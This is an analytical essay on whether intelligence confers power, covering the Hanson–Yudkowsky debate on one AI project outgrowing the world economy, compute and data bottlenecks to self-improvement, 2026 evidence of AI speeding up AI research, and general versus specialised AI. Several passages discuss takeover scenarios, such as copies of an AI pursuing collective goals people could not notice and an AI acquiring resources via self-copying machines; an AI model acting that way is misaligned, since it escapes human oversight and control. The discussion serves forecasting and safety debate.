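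For example, suppose a country has 10,000 able men and 100 brilliant ones. Through luck, 1 per cent of the able men and 2 per cent of the brilliant ones reach the top. Another 5 per cent of the able men, and all the other brilliant ones, reach the level just below. Brilliant men make up 2 of the 102 people at the top, but 98 of the 598 just below. Average ability is therefore lower at the top than just below it, even though a brilliant man is twice as likely as an able one to reach the top.

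This doesn't prove that returns to intelligence are constant, but it does mean that researchers have to follow people of different abilities and see what they achieve, instead of measuring how intelligent successful people are. Terviö cites a Finnish study of this kind, in which about 7 per cent of men with the highest score on a visual reasoning test became inventors, compared with less than 1 per cent of those below the median. In the United States, David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and colleagues followed children who scored in the top 1 per cent on university entrance tests at about 13. Those in the top quarter of that group later earned more doctorates and patents than those in the bottom quarter. In research and invention, at least, the benefits of higher intelligence continue well beyond the level of the typical chief executive.

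### Power that comes from other people

Patel argues that power depends less on clever planning than on having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. On this view, Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the US government as legitimate, and that government gives its president authority. Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy are misleading because their designers set out to reward strategic reasoning and left out most other sources of power.

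Patel also guesses that extreme power may be even less closely linked to abstract intelligence than to height. The reverse is true in Swedish business, where the median chief executive of a large company stood out more for intelligence than for height. But the army psychologists' interview was a better predictor than either trait of who would run a company, which supports Patel's broader point.

Authority explains how a president can act, but not why that person became president rather than someone else. Winning trust takes judgement about what other people want and believe, which depends partly on general intelligence. Dal Bó and colleagues found that Swedish politicians scored higher on cognitive tests than their brothers, so family background does not fully explain their high scores. Intelligence may therefore help people to acquire authority, even if their power afterwards comes mostly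 from the authority itself.

Barak and Edelman also argue that an AI would have a larger advantage as an engineer than as a chief executive. A bridge can be judged when it is finished, but nobody can judge a ten-year strategy until much of it has played out. Because small unpredictable events can change what happens to companies and countries, a brilliant forecaster can, past a certain point, do no better than someone using a simple rule of thumb. Barak and Edelman conclude that humans using AI tools for short-term tasks could compete with an AI that made its own long-term plans.

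This is a good reason to doubt plans that depend on predicting every reply. But leaders can revise their plans as events unfold, and small advantages in each decision can accumulate. A company that grows 2 per cent a year faster than its rival doubles in size relative to that rival in 35 years, even if no one in the company can predict events more than a year ahead.

### Chess with a missing piece

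Chess provides a rough measure of how many resources skill can replace, because the stronger player can start with fewer pieces. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon played six games against Komodo, one of the strongest chess programs, which began each game without one of its knights. Komodo's rating was about 1,000 points higher than Smerdon's. With equal pieces, the standard rating formula gives the weaker player an expected score of:

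1/(1 + 10^(1000/400)) ≈ 0.3%

With the extra knight, Smerdon won 5–1. (Programs and people get their ratings by playing different opponents, so the gap of 1,000 points is approximate.)

A single knight outweighed an enormous difference in skill, but that result depended on how Komodo played. Most chess programs choose moves by assuming that the opponent will reply perfectly, which is a poor way to recover from a losing position. The developers of another program, Leela Chess Zero, later trained versions to play with a piece missing. These versions keep the position complicated and steer towards mistakes that humans tend to make, and they have beaten grandmasters in fast games despite starting without a knight. A different kind of skill therefore made up for a disadvantage that Komodo's could not. Skill still has limits, because a player with only a king can never win.

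The analogy fails in ways that help both sides of the argument. A chess player can't invent a new piece, persuade the opponent's pieces to change sides or trade for more pawns. Much of the power of general intelligence comes from doing such things, so chess may understate what it can achieve with few resources. But chess players see the whole board and know all the rules, which makes careful calculation more useful than it is in business or politics. Opponents outside chess can also call for help, refuse to play or use the same computer program, and someone trying to take power from a government may start with a much greater disadvantage than a missing knight.

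### Beyond the human range

Data on people cannot show what would happen far above human intelligence. An IQ score ranks a person within a population and does not measure an absolute amount of thinking ability. An IQ of 200 corresponds to about 1 person in 76 billion, and only about 8 billion people are alive, so no study could include a group with that score. People with very different scores also have brains that share the same basic design, run at similar speeds and need sleep, while an AI could differ from a person in ways that no two people differ from each other.

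Extending a curve beyond the data adds to the uncertainty. Suppose *x* is intelligence in standard deviations above the human average. Here are three possible rules for how much a person or machine achieves:

| Returns to intelligence | Formula | Achievement at *x* = 3 | Achievement at *x* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing | 20(1 − e^(−*x*/20)) | 2.8 | 18 |
| Constant | *x* | 3.0 | 50 |
| Accelerating | 20(e^(*x*/20) − 1) | 3.2 | 224 |

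The three rules almost agree within the human range, and luck and measurement error would make them very hard to tell apart. Far above it, the highest prediction is 12 times the lowest. (It isn't even clear that 50 standard deviations would mean anything, since the unit comes from differences between people.)

Comparing species covers a much wider range of intelligence than comparing people. No chimpanzee can run a company, whatever its social skills or ambition, so the returns to intelligence must be large somewhere between chimpanzees and humans. But humans also learn far more from earlier generations than chimpanzees do, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of this knowledge from that of intelligence. Returns to intelligence above the human range would also depend on how much other inputs, such as equipment and time for experiments, limited what extra thinking could achieve.

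### Whether a group's intelligence matters more

In *Hive Mind* (2015) the economist Garett Jones argues that people benefit more from living among intelligent people than from being intelligent themselves. Within a country, one extra IQ point goes with about 1 per cent higher wages. Between countries, one extra point of average IQ goes with roughly 6 per cent higher income per person. Jones thinks the difference arises because people's intelligence also benefits others. In Jones's account, more intelligent populations save more, cooperate more and choose better policies, and skilled workers are more productive alongside other skilled workers.

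Patel uses the engineer Richard Trevithick as an example. Trevithick built high-pressure steam engines but died in poverty, while Britain, which had many such people, became richer and more powerful than its rivals.

Experiments provide some support for the claim about cooperation. Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos had people with higher and lower intelligence scores play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly in separate groups. Cooperation started at similar levels, then rose in the higher-scoring groups and fell in the lower-scoring ones. A player who defects gains at once but loses later when others retaliate, so it helps to think ahead. These results show that intelligence can help a group in a simple game, but not how much it adds to a country's income.

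The national figures are much less reliable. Many come from a collection that Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen published in 2002, which had test results for only 81 countries and estimated more than 100 others from their neighbours. Some samples were tiny or plainly unrepresentative. The figure for Equatorial Guinea, for example, came from children in a home for the developmentally disabled in Spain. Lynn and Vanhanen put the average for sub-Saharan Africa at about 70, but in 2010 Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reviewed a wider set of studies and arrived at about 80. Comparing even the revised figure with averages elsewhere assumes that a test measures the same ability in people with very different schooling and experience of tests. International school exams use better samples, and countries that score higher on them tend to have faster economic growth, but the exams measure what schools teach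 as well as general intelligence.

Better data would still not show whether intelligence makes countries rich. Richer countries have better food, health care and schools, all of which can raise test scores. In Finland, the army's average score rose by the equivalent of about 6 IQ points between men born in 1962 and those born around 1975, according to Terviö's figures. That is too fast for genetic change. Good government could also raise both income and scores. South Koreans are more than 20 times richer than North Koreans, although the two populations were one country until 1945, so institutions can produce a gap this large without any prior difference in intelligence.

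Jones is probably right that some benefits of intelligence go to other people, but the comparison between countries cannot show how large they are. Where such spillovers are large, a group of intelligent people could outcompete other groups even if its cleverest members gained little for themselves. Patel similarly expects automated firms to outcompete others by ordinary commercial means, without any single AI system outthinking everyone. A reader of Patel's essay replied that thousands of nearly identical copies of one AI could pursue their collective goals in ways that people would struggle to prevent or even notice. A single system could then have many of the advantages of a group.

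## The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate on general intelligence and specialisation

In late 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky began arguing, on a blog they shared, about whether one AI project could outgrow the rest of the world economy. Yudkowsky thought that a system able to improve its own general reasoning might do so within weeks or even hours. Hanson thought that ability comes from many partly specialised tools, that useful inventions spread, and that an economy full of trading partners outgrows any project that works alone. They debated in person in 2011, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts and the transcript. ("Foom" is a joking word for a sudden leap in ability.)

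Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected machines to speed up growth enormously. Hanson had estimated that the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years when everyone foraged, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years in the industrial age. After another jump of that size, it would double every few weeks or months. They disagreed about whether this growth would happen inside one project, which could then control everything else, or across the whole economy.

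### A company that improves its own tools

Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that help to improve one another. It plans to use each improved version to build the next, and to keep the results secret until it can undercut most of the world's industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this could work, given that at most three bursts of mutual improvement in history had noticeably changed the growth rate of the world economy.

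The closest real example Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to get better at improving computers. In 1968 Engelbart showed a thousand computer professionals a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team was years ahead of everyone else, yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools depend on thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

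Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop lacked the most important step, because better software helped the team write and share documents but did not change the brains they thought with. An AI that redesigned itself would be improving the same intelligence it used to design further improvements.

Such a loop can fizzle out or explode. Suppose each improvement makes possible further improvements *k* times as large. If *k* is 0.9, a first gain of 1 unit leads to another 0.9, then 0.81, and the total never passes 10. If *k* is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone adds more than 100 units. Yudkowsky compared this with a nuclear chain reaction, which dies away when each fission triggers fewer than one more on average and grows when it triggers more than one. The comparison shows that a sudden explosion is possible, but not that *k* is likely to be above 1, or to stay there once the easy improvements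 run out.

### Hanson's "betterness" argument

In a 2011 blog post, "The Betterness Explosion", Hanson parodied the idea of an intelligence explosion by replacing "intelligence" with "betterness". He imagined someone discovering a general theory of betterness, using it to become better at finding betterness, and soon being better than the rest of the world at everything. Nobody worries about this, he argued, because "better" only sums up countless separate improvements to things such as cars, recipes and laws. Hanson thinks that "intelligence" is a similar summary, an average of ability across many mental tasks, and that raising the average means improving a great many things one at a time.

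The parody works less well for intelligence, because people's scores on different mental tests share a general factor, whereas the quality of a recipe doesn't predict the quality of a car. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a passage in which Hanson explains the general factor by proposing that each task draws on many separate parts of the brain. Two tasks that share some of those parts will then have correlated scores even if the brain has no single general faculty. That may be true of people, but it doesn't settle the matter for AI, because a developer with one learning method that improved all the parts together wouldn't need a general faculty either.

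The same passage lists 15 objections to a sudden takeover by one project. These include claims that changes in overall design had mattered only modestly in 60 years of AI research, that better hardware seemed to drive better algorithms, and that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses. Hanson also thinks that humans beat other primates mainly by sharing culture, so the gap between humans and other primates, on which Yudkowsky had relied heavily, is poor evidence that a small change in brain design brings great power. The passage is dense, and Muehlhauser agreed with a reader that the works it cites support its claims less strongly than its wording suggests.

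Hanson later asked how "lumpy" progress is. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, he pointed out that the most-cited papers in every field receive only a small fraction of all citations, and that the best locomotives improved through many small steps with an occasional larger one. If AI progress is like this, no single discovery should put one team far ahead.

Yudkowsky saw AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind described in 2017, as a counterexample to Hanson's view. It learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without any human games, and after three days it could beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Hanson replied that Go has simple, fixed rules, so a large jump in Go is weak evidence about work that needs many kinds of knowledge.

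### How quickly rivals catch up

In 2008 Hanson listed factors that determine how far the best competitor pulls ahead. A winner gets further ahead when past wins make future wins easier, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. Rivals stay closer when information leaks, when firms share technical standards, and when they need one another's products. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. They disagreed about how much each factor matters.

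Leaks matter less as progress gets faster. Suppose a project doubles how much it gets out of each unit of resources every *d* months, and everyone else copies each advance *m* months later. Its lead per unit of resources then settles at:

2^(*m*/*d*)

If advances take six months to leak to rivals, a leader whose productivity doubles every year is only about 1.4 times as productive as they are. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as productive. At that rate, a project with a ten-thousandth of the world's resources would still produce far less than everyone else, but if its productivity doubled every two weeks, it would be about 8,000 times as productive and would nearly match the rest of the world's output. Hanson's argument therefore holds only if leaks speed up along with progress. They might, since rivals would also have fast AI systems, but turning stolen or published ideas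 into working machines still takes time.

### Division of labour and comparative advantage

The economic case against a lone project goes back to Adam Smith. In 1776 he described a pin factory where ten workers split the job into about 18 steps and made 48,000 pins a day. Smith thought one untrained person working alone could not make 20. Specialists get more practice, waste no time switching tasks and can use machines built for a single step. Smith added that the size of the market limits how far people can specialise. A project that shuts itself off from the world therefore gives up most of these gains.

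Copies of an AI could specialise among themselves, however, and a million of them would make a sizeable market. Hanson expects such a large system to have the coordination problems of a large firm. One reply is that training can adjust every part of an AI towards the same objective, which no manager can do to employees. This reply seems strong for the parts of one neural network, but weaker for many copies working for months on different jobs.

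In 1817 David Ricardo showed that trade can benefit both sides even when one of them is better at everything. Here is an example with an AI and a person:

| | Reports per day | Meals per day | Meals given up for each report |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 200 | 2 |
| Person | 1 | 10 | 10 |

The AI is better at both tasks, but the person gives up less by cooking, and so has a comparative advantage in meals. Suppose they trade at five meals per report. The person cooks ten meals, sells five and ends the day with five meals and a report. Without trade, the person could have had five meals but only half a report. The AI gets five meals for one report, whereas cooking them would have taken the time it needs to produce two and a half reports.

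Comparative advantage guarantees that such a trade exists, but not that the weaker party can live on the proceeds. The person cooks a twentieth as much as the AI, so no employer will pay them more than a twentieth of what it costs to rent the AI. If renting it costs $2,000 a day, a cook can earn up to $100. If more chips and cheaper electricity bring the price down to $40, the cook can earn at most $2, which may be far less than rent and food cost. People could grow their own food, but only if they owned land that the AI economy had not made too expensive. Horses still had a comparative advantage in something after tractors arrived, but the work of most horses was no longer worth the cost of their feed.

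Hanson accepts this. In *The Age of Em* (2016), his book about a future economy of copied human minds, he predicts that wages will fall so low that ordinary humans will have to live on what they own. Trade also depends on property rights. Yudkowsky takes little comfort from comparative advantage because a system powerful enough to take what it wants for less than the market price would have no economic reason to trade.

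### How much extra thinking can achieve

Economists often describe complementary inputs with this production formula:

*Y* = (*aK*^*ρ* + (1 − *a*)*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

*Y* is output, *L* is cognitive work, and *K* is everything else, such as machines, energy, materials and time for experiments. The weight *a* reflects how much *K* matters at the start. The number *ρ* (rho) measures how easily one input can replace the other. At *ρ* = 1 they are perfect substitutes. When *ρ* is below 0, a shortage of either puts a ceiling on output, because *L*^*ρ* shrinks towards zero as *L* grows, leaving:

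*Y* = *a*^(1/*ρ*) × *K*

With *a* = 0.5 and *K* = 1, the ceiling is 2 when *ρ* = −1 and 16 when *ρ* = −0.25. There is no ceiling when *ρ* = 0.

| Cognitive work (*L*) | Output if *ρ* = −1 | Output if *ρ* = −0.25 | Output if *ρ* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 10.9 | 100 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 16 | Unlimited |

If *ρ* is −1, a superintelligence with an ordinary factory would produce barely more than a clever human team with the same factory. If *ρ* is 0, ten thousand times as much thinking would produce a hundred times as much output, and a project with a lot of intelligence but little else could do very well.

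The ceiling also rises in proportion to *K*, so it matters a lot whether intelligence can expand *K*. Suppose an economy puts 5 per cent of its output into new machines and nothing wears out. Starting with *K*, *L* and *Y* all equal to 1, *K* grows by 5 per cent a year and doubles in about 14 years. With unlimited cognitive work and *ρ* = −1, output is twice *K*, so *K* grows by 10 per cent a year and doubles in about 7 years. With *ρ* = −0.25, *K* grows by 80 per cent a year and doubles in about 14 months. So even if there is a ceiling on what extra thinking can do this year, growth over a decade can still be much faster.

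This suits Hanson's picture of an accelerating economy, in which a project short of *K* has to buy it from others. Yudkowsky imagined that an AI might avoid this by designing tiny self-copying machines, getting laboratories to make the first parts by mail order, and soon having all the *K* it needed. Hanson called such hopes of self-sufficiency "dreams of autarky", because real production relies on increasingly long supply chains. Nobody has built machines like the ones Yudkowsky imagined, though bacteria show that very small things can copy themselves quickly from simple materials.

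### Whether computing power limits self-improvement

The formula also applies to AI research, where *L* is the work of AI researchers, *K* is the computing power for their experiments, and *Y* is the pace at which AI software improves. Epoch AI, a research group, argued that a shortage of computing power would soon stall self-improving software. It cited an estimate for American manufacturing equivalent to *ρ* = −0.4, which would limit software progress to about six times its current pace.

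Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, replied in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) that the factory estimates come from settings where the ratio of workers to machines varied by about a factor of two, while automated research could change it by many thousands. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Also, more efficient software lets a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips, so the supposedly fixed input would grow. Davidson thinks *ρ* is probably between −0.2 and 0 for AI research, which allows progress at least 32 times as fast as today. Even so, Davidson gave only a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software would improve by the equivalent of a factor of 100,000 in under a year without more hardware.

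One commenter objected to the formula itself. Computing power for AI experiments had grown about 100-million-fold in 13 years, while the number of researchers had grown perhaps a few thousandfold. If the two inputs strongly complemented each other, the shortage of researchers should have made extra chips nearly useless, yet companies kept buying them. Davidson found this persuasive against the simple version of the formula. But the objection is weaker if researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. Those models have grown at least as fast as the supply of chips, so the number of such experiments a company can run has hardly changed.

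Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu then tried to estimate *ρ* from the spending of four AI companies. When they counted all computing power, it looked like a good substitute for researchers. When they counted experiments near the size of the largest models, computing power and researchers looked like strong complements. The dispute over *ρ* is therefore largely about whether researchers can learn what they need to know about large models from small experiments.

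### Whether progress would keep accelerating

Even with no ceiling, ideas get harder to find. Forethought measures the returns to research as *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort to date doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that research speeds up in step with software. Progress then accelerates only if *r* is above 1. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two take about 10 and 8 months when *r* is 1.4, but about 16 and 22 months when *r* is 0.7.

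Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers whether a lack of training data would change this. Today's AI learns from things that humans wrote or built, and companies pay experts to produce more. An AI better than every expert would have to create its own, better examples, which is harder. Self-improving AI would also face what Forethought calls a "paradigm tax". Current models learned today's methods from millions of human posts and programs, but no such material would exist for a method that an AI invented last week.

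Forethought thinks that these problems would slow self-improvement, probably by no more than a factor of two, but that it would still accelerate. If every doubling took 50 per cent longer, steps of 12, 10 and 8 months would become 18, 15 and 12, which still get shorter. This holds as long as the slowdown factor stays at 1.5. If the factor grew by a quarter with each step, all three steps would take about 18 or 19 months and the acceleration would disappear. Forethought gives reasons to expect a steady factor, but no measurements. It also concedes that if some advances work only when models get more chips as well as more data, *r* could halve, which might well prevent an explosion.

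Forethought notes that a network trained on chess is no good at Go, but the same learning method worked for both games. An AI that found a method as efficient as human learning could therefore pick up most jobs quickly. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their work for four months, the AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from in each one. The many specialised skills in Hanson's 2008 argument would still exist, but one general learner could acquire them all.

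Several critics doubt that the data would be so easy to get. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, the researcher Tom Reed argues that AI research itself includes many skills that people have never written down. Reed expects that even if every employee at the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, the first round of recordings would fail and the delays would add up to years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training exercises for AI developers, says the work already depends on a small number of human experts. Patel expects models to need "mind-stretching amounts" of expert examples in every field. These objections are more about how long the process would take than whether it could happen. This matters to Hanson's case because a slower process gives rivals longer to catch up.

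### Measurements from 2026

The debate gained some data in November 2026, when OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before further training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast.

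This looks like the start of Yudkowsky's loop, but it may have a more mundane explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had struggled for about two years to scale up this kind of training. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once, using chips it already had, which would produce a sudden drop in loss without any self-improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

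Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems by trial and error. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models with roughly the same loss, GPT-4o and o3, which scored 127 and 149 for capability. Loss can therefore miss large gains in capability, and a sharper fall in loss does not necessarily mean an equally sharp rise in capability.

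More direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing staff. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with AI assistance accounting for roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks.

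The blogger nostalgebraist questions how much of this is due to AI assistance. In a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's rate of progress also doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason step by step. Coding agents were too weak then to be the cause. Anthropic's doubling came in late 2025 and could be the same one-time gain arriving later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also credits reasoning models for the acceleration it found in three of four measures. If nostalgebraist is right, progress should continue at its new rate instead of accelerating again.

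A doubling in speed is also weak evidence about *ρ*, since output can double even if *ρ* = −1. With equal weights, a tenfold speed-up without faster growth in computing power would rule out any value below about −0.3. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that on real research inside OpenAI and Google, AI could reliably handle tasks only about a thirtieth to a fortieth as long as extrapolations from benchmarks suggest.

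### Which predictions came true

Hanson was right that progress would take a huge amount of accumulated detail and many contributors, whereas Yudkowsky had thought that a small team with the right insight might be enough. The leading AI companies sell products while they develop new ones, depend on outside chipmakers and, according to Transformer, spend tens of billions of dollars a year on computing and billions more on data. Ideas also leak between companies, as Hanson expected. Companies can train cheaper models on the outputs of better ones, and Anthropic alleges that three Chinese companies did this with its models.

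Hanson's timing forecasts have done badly. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away and that the current boom looked much like earlier ones. Seven years later, AI is speeding up AI research at one of the leading companies, and forecasters mostly expected this to happen later. Hanson had also expected copies of human brains to arrive before human-designed AI.

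Yudkowsky can claim to have predicted that general learning methods would achieve a great deal. In 2008 Hanson admired Cyc, a project whose staff typed in common-sense facts by hand. Modern models need a vast store of knowledge, as Hanson said, but they acquire it by applying one learning method to enormous amounts of text. Yudkowsky did not foresee this approach, and he scorned researchers who hoped to build minds from neural networks they did not understand. When OpenAI published its loss figures, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

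Yudkowsky's central prediction, that one project would pull ahead of all others, has not come true, but it has not failed either. It concerns an AI that can improve itself without human researchers, and METR found that AI at Anthropic was still assisting its researchers.

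## General-purpose and specialised AI systems in competition

General and specialised AI systems compete for the same work, and buyers can switch between them in minutes, so their competition is easier to observe than competition between species. The people who build these systems disagree about which kind will win, and some deny that general intelligence exists. In December 2025 Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, called general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports.

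### Whether human intelligence is general

LeCun thinks that people seem general to themselves only because they can't perceive the problems they are bad at. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, developed this argument two months after the podcast. Its example is Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, who loses to programs that are not especially hard to write. Carlsen is good at chess only in comparison with other humans, who are bad at it.

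Hassabis answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. A universal intelligence would do well at every problem a computer could solve in principle. A general intelligence, as Hassabis uses the term, has a design that could *learn* to solve any such problem given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains and today's large AI models roughly fit that description. Although people play chess imperfectly, he gives more weight to the fact that they invented it.

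Goldfeder and colleagues reply that humans are neither universal nor general. Even if a brain could learn anything given unlimited resources, real brains have little memory, time and attention, so they can master only a small fraction of possible problems.

The sliver of possible problems that an intelligence can solve is certainly thin. Even if every problem supplied just ten yes-or-no facts and asked for a yes-or-no answer, the facts could combine in 1,024 ways. A problem can assign either answer to each combination, so there would be 2^1024 problems, or about 10^308. But nearly all of these have arbitrary answers and nobody wants to solve them, so failing at them hardly counts against an intelligence. Hassabis's test, on the other hand, is too easy to pass. A 1980s home computer with unlimited memory could also run any program, and nobody would call it intelligent. Success in competition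 depends on how many *useful* problems a system can handle with the resources it has.

Hassabis's position is closer to that of Goldfeder and colleagues than it sounds. He concedes that any finite system has to specialise somewhat in the problems it will meet, and he told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level general intelligence, according to Fortune (2026). Goldfeder and colleagues want AI to aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to beat people at anything people do and also learn useful things that people can't. They would measure it by how fast it picks up new skills. Most people mean a capacity to learn many kinds of task when they talk about general intelligence, so Goldfeder and colleagues are mainly objecting to the idea that one trained system should do everything.

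### The case for specialised systems

One of their arguments is that a developer with a fixed amount of energy and computing power will get better results by devoting it to a few tasks than by spreading it over many. As the number of tasks grows without limit, the share for each falls towards zero. They cite AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, whose accuracy comes from a design and training data chosen for that task. They doubt that a system built both to predict protein shapes and to fold laundry would match a specialist at either.

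Tasks can also interfere with one another when a single model learns them all, which researchers call negative transfer. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model to reduce its errors. Suppose one of those numbers should be 1 for translating French and 5 for reading X-rays, and the error on each task is the square of the distance from its ideal value. The best compromise is 3, which gives an error of 4 on both tasks, while two separate models would have no error. The interference disappears if the model can store a separate number for each task and can tell which task it is doing. When tasks have a common structure, training on one can improve performance on the other.

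Goldfeder and colleagues accept the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that general methods using more computing power tend to beat methods built on human expertise. They say this concerns how developers build a system, not what they build it for. A protein system may need less and less hand-coded knowledge of proteins and still gain from working only on proteins. The distinction is fair, but it means their argument has to depend on the budget, interference and the mathematical result they invoke most often.

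### What the no free lunch theorems prove

David Wolpert and William Macready published the theorem for search problems in 1997. Let *f* be a rule that gives each of a finite number of options a score from a finite list. A search algorithm tries *m* different options, one after another, and can use the scores so far to pick the next. Let Φ be any measure of success that depends only on the scores found. Then for any two algorithms *A* and *B*:

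Σ E(Φ | *f*, *m*, *A*) = Σ E(Φ | *f*, *m*, *B*)

where the sum runs over every possible *f*. If *A* beats *B* on some problems, *B* must beat *A* by the same total amount on the rest. An algorithm that always moves towards better scores does no better on this average than one that always moves towards worse ones.

Under the no-free-lunch theorem for learning from examples, if every way of labelling the examples is equally likely, every learner will average 50 per cent correct on yes-or-no cases it hasn't seen. Suppose the sky can be blue or green on each of 11 days, and all 2,048 possible sequences are equally likely. After ten blue days, two sequences remain, one ending in blue and one in green. They are still equally likely, so the ten blue days don't help predict the eleventh.

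*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) uses the example of a sky that has been blue for a thousand years to show how unreasonable it is to assume that all sequences are equally likely. The assumption rules out learning before anyone has collected evidence, even though it looks neutral. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz, quoted in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022), says that people who make this assumption are certain in advance that the world is irregular.

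Real problems are far from a random sample of all possible problems. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) measures the structure in a set of data by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it. Of all possible lists of 1,000 yes-or-no labels, fewer than one in 10^29 can be compressed by a tenth or more, to a program of at most 900 binary digits. Yet when the team used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real datasets, most of the label sets shrank considerably.

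The structure also seems to carry over between fields. The team rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks into fake pictures, then used them to train networks designed for photographs. The networks learned to predict new cases better than chance, even though neighbouring "pixels" were unrelated. GPT-3, an early language model, strongly favoured simple number sequences over complicated ones, and so did untrained versions of it. A learner that favours simple patterns therefore starts with an advantage in many fields.

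Even where different problems need different learners, one program can choose among them. Suppose it tries 1,000 learners and keeps the one that does best on 10,000 fresh examples. Under a standard bound, we can be 95 per cent confident that this learner's true error rate is at most 2.2 percentage points higher than its error rate on those examples. With a million learners, the margin rises only to 2.9 points.

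Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, agrees that the theorems don't describe the real world. They treat all problems as equally likely as a mathematical device for separating an algorithm's contribution to performance from that of its surroundings. An algorithm's performance depends on how closely it matches the problems it is used on. But Wolpert warns that the fact that the world has structure does not establish which algorithm suits that structure. For example, scientists prefer theories that have predicted well so far, but there are just as many possible worlds in which preferring theories that have predicted badly would work better as worlds in which it would work worse.

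According to Wolpert and Macready's no-free-lunch theorem, a protein specialist, a general learner and a system that guesses all perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. The theorem therefore does not favour specialists, but defenders of general learners still need evidence about this world. The experiments by Goldblum and colleagues are a start. Goldfeder and colleagues restate the theorem as a claim about dividing finite energy among tasks, which is a different argument that Wolpert and Macready did not prove.

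### How one model can absorb many skills

The budget argument also has a gap, because it leaves out the training that different tasks can share. Suppose that reaching expert level in each of ten fields takes 100 units of training, and that 80 of those units go on skills every field needs, such as understanding language and following an argument. Ten specialists would take 1,000 units, while one generalist would take 80 + 10 × 20 = 280. With a budget of only 100 units, the generalist would have 2 left for each field after the shared training and would lose to every specialist, as Goldfeder and colleagues expect. But if the customers in each field can pay for 100 units, a company that serves all ten fields can spend 1,000, more than three times what it needs to match the specialists. If the fields had nothing in common, the generalist would need as much training as the ten specialists combined.

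Much of the human division of labour exists to get round limits that software doesn't have. Each doctor has to learn medicine separately, and a doctor who also qualified as a lawyer could practise only one profession at a time. A company can train a model once and copy it, then use one copy to draft contracts while another reads scans, so neither skill goes unused for lack of time.

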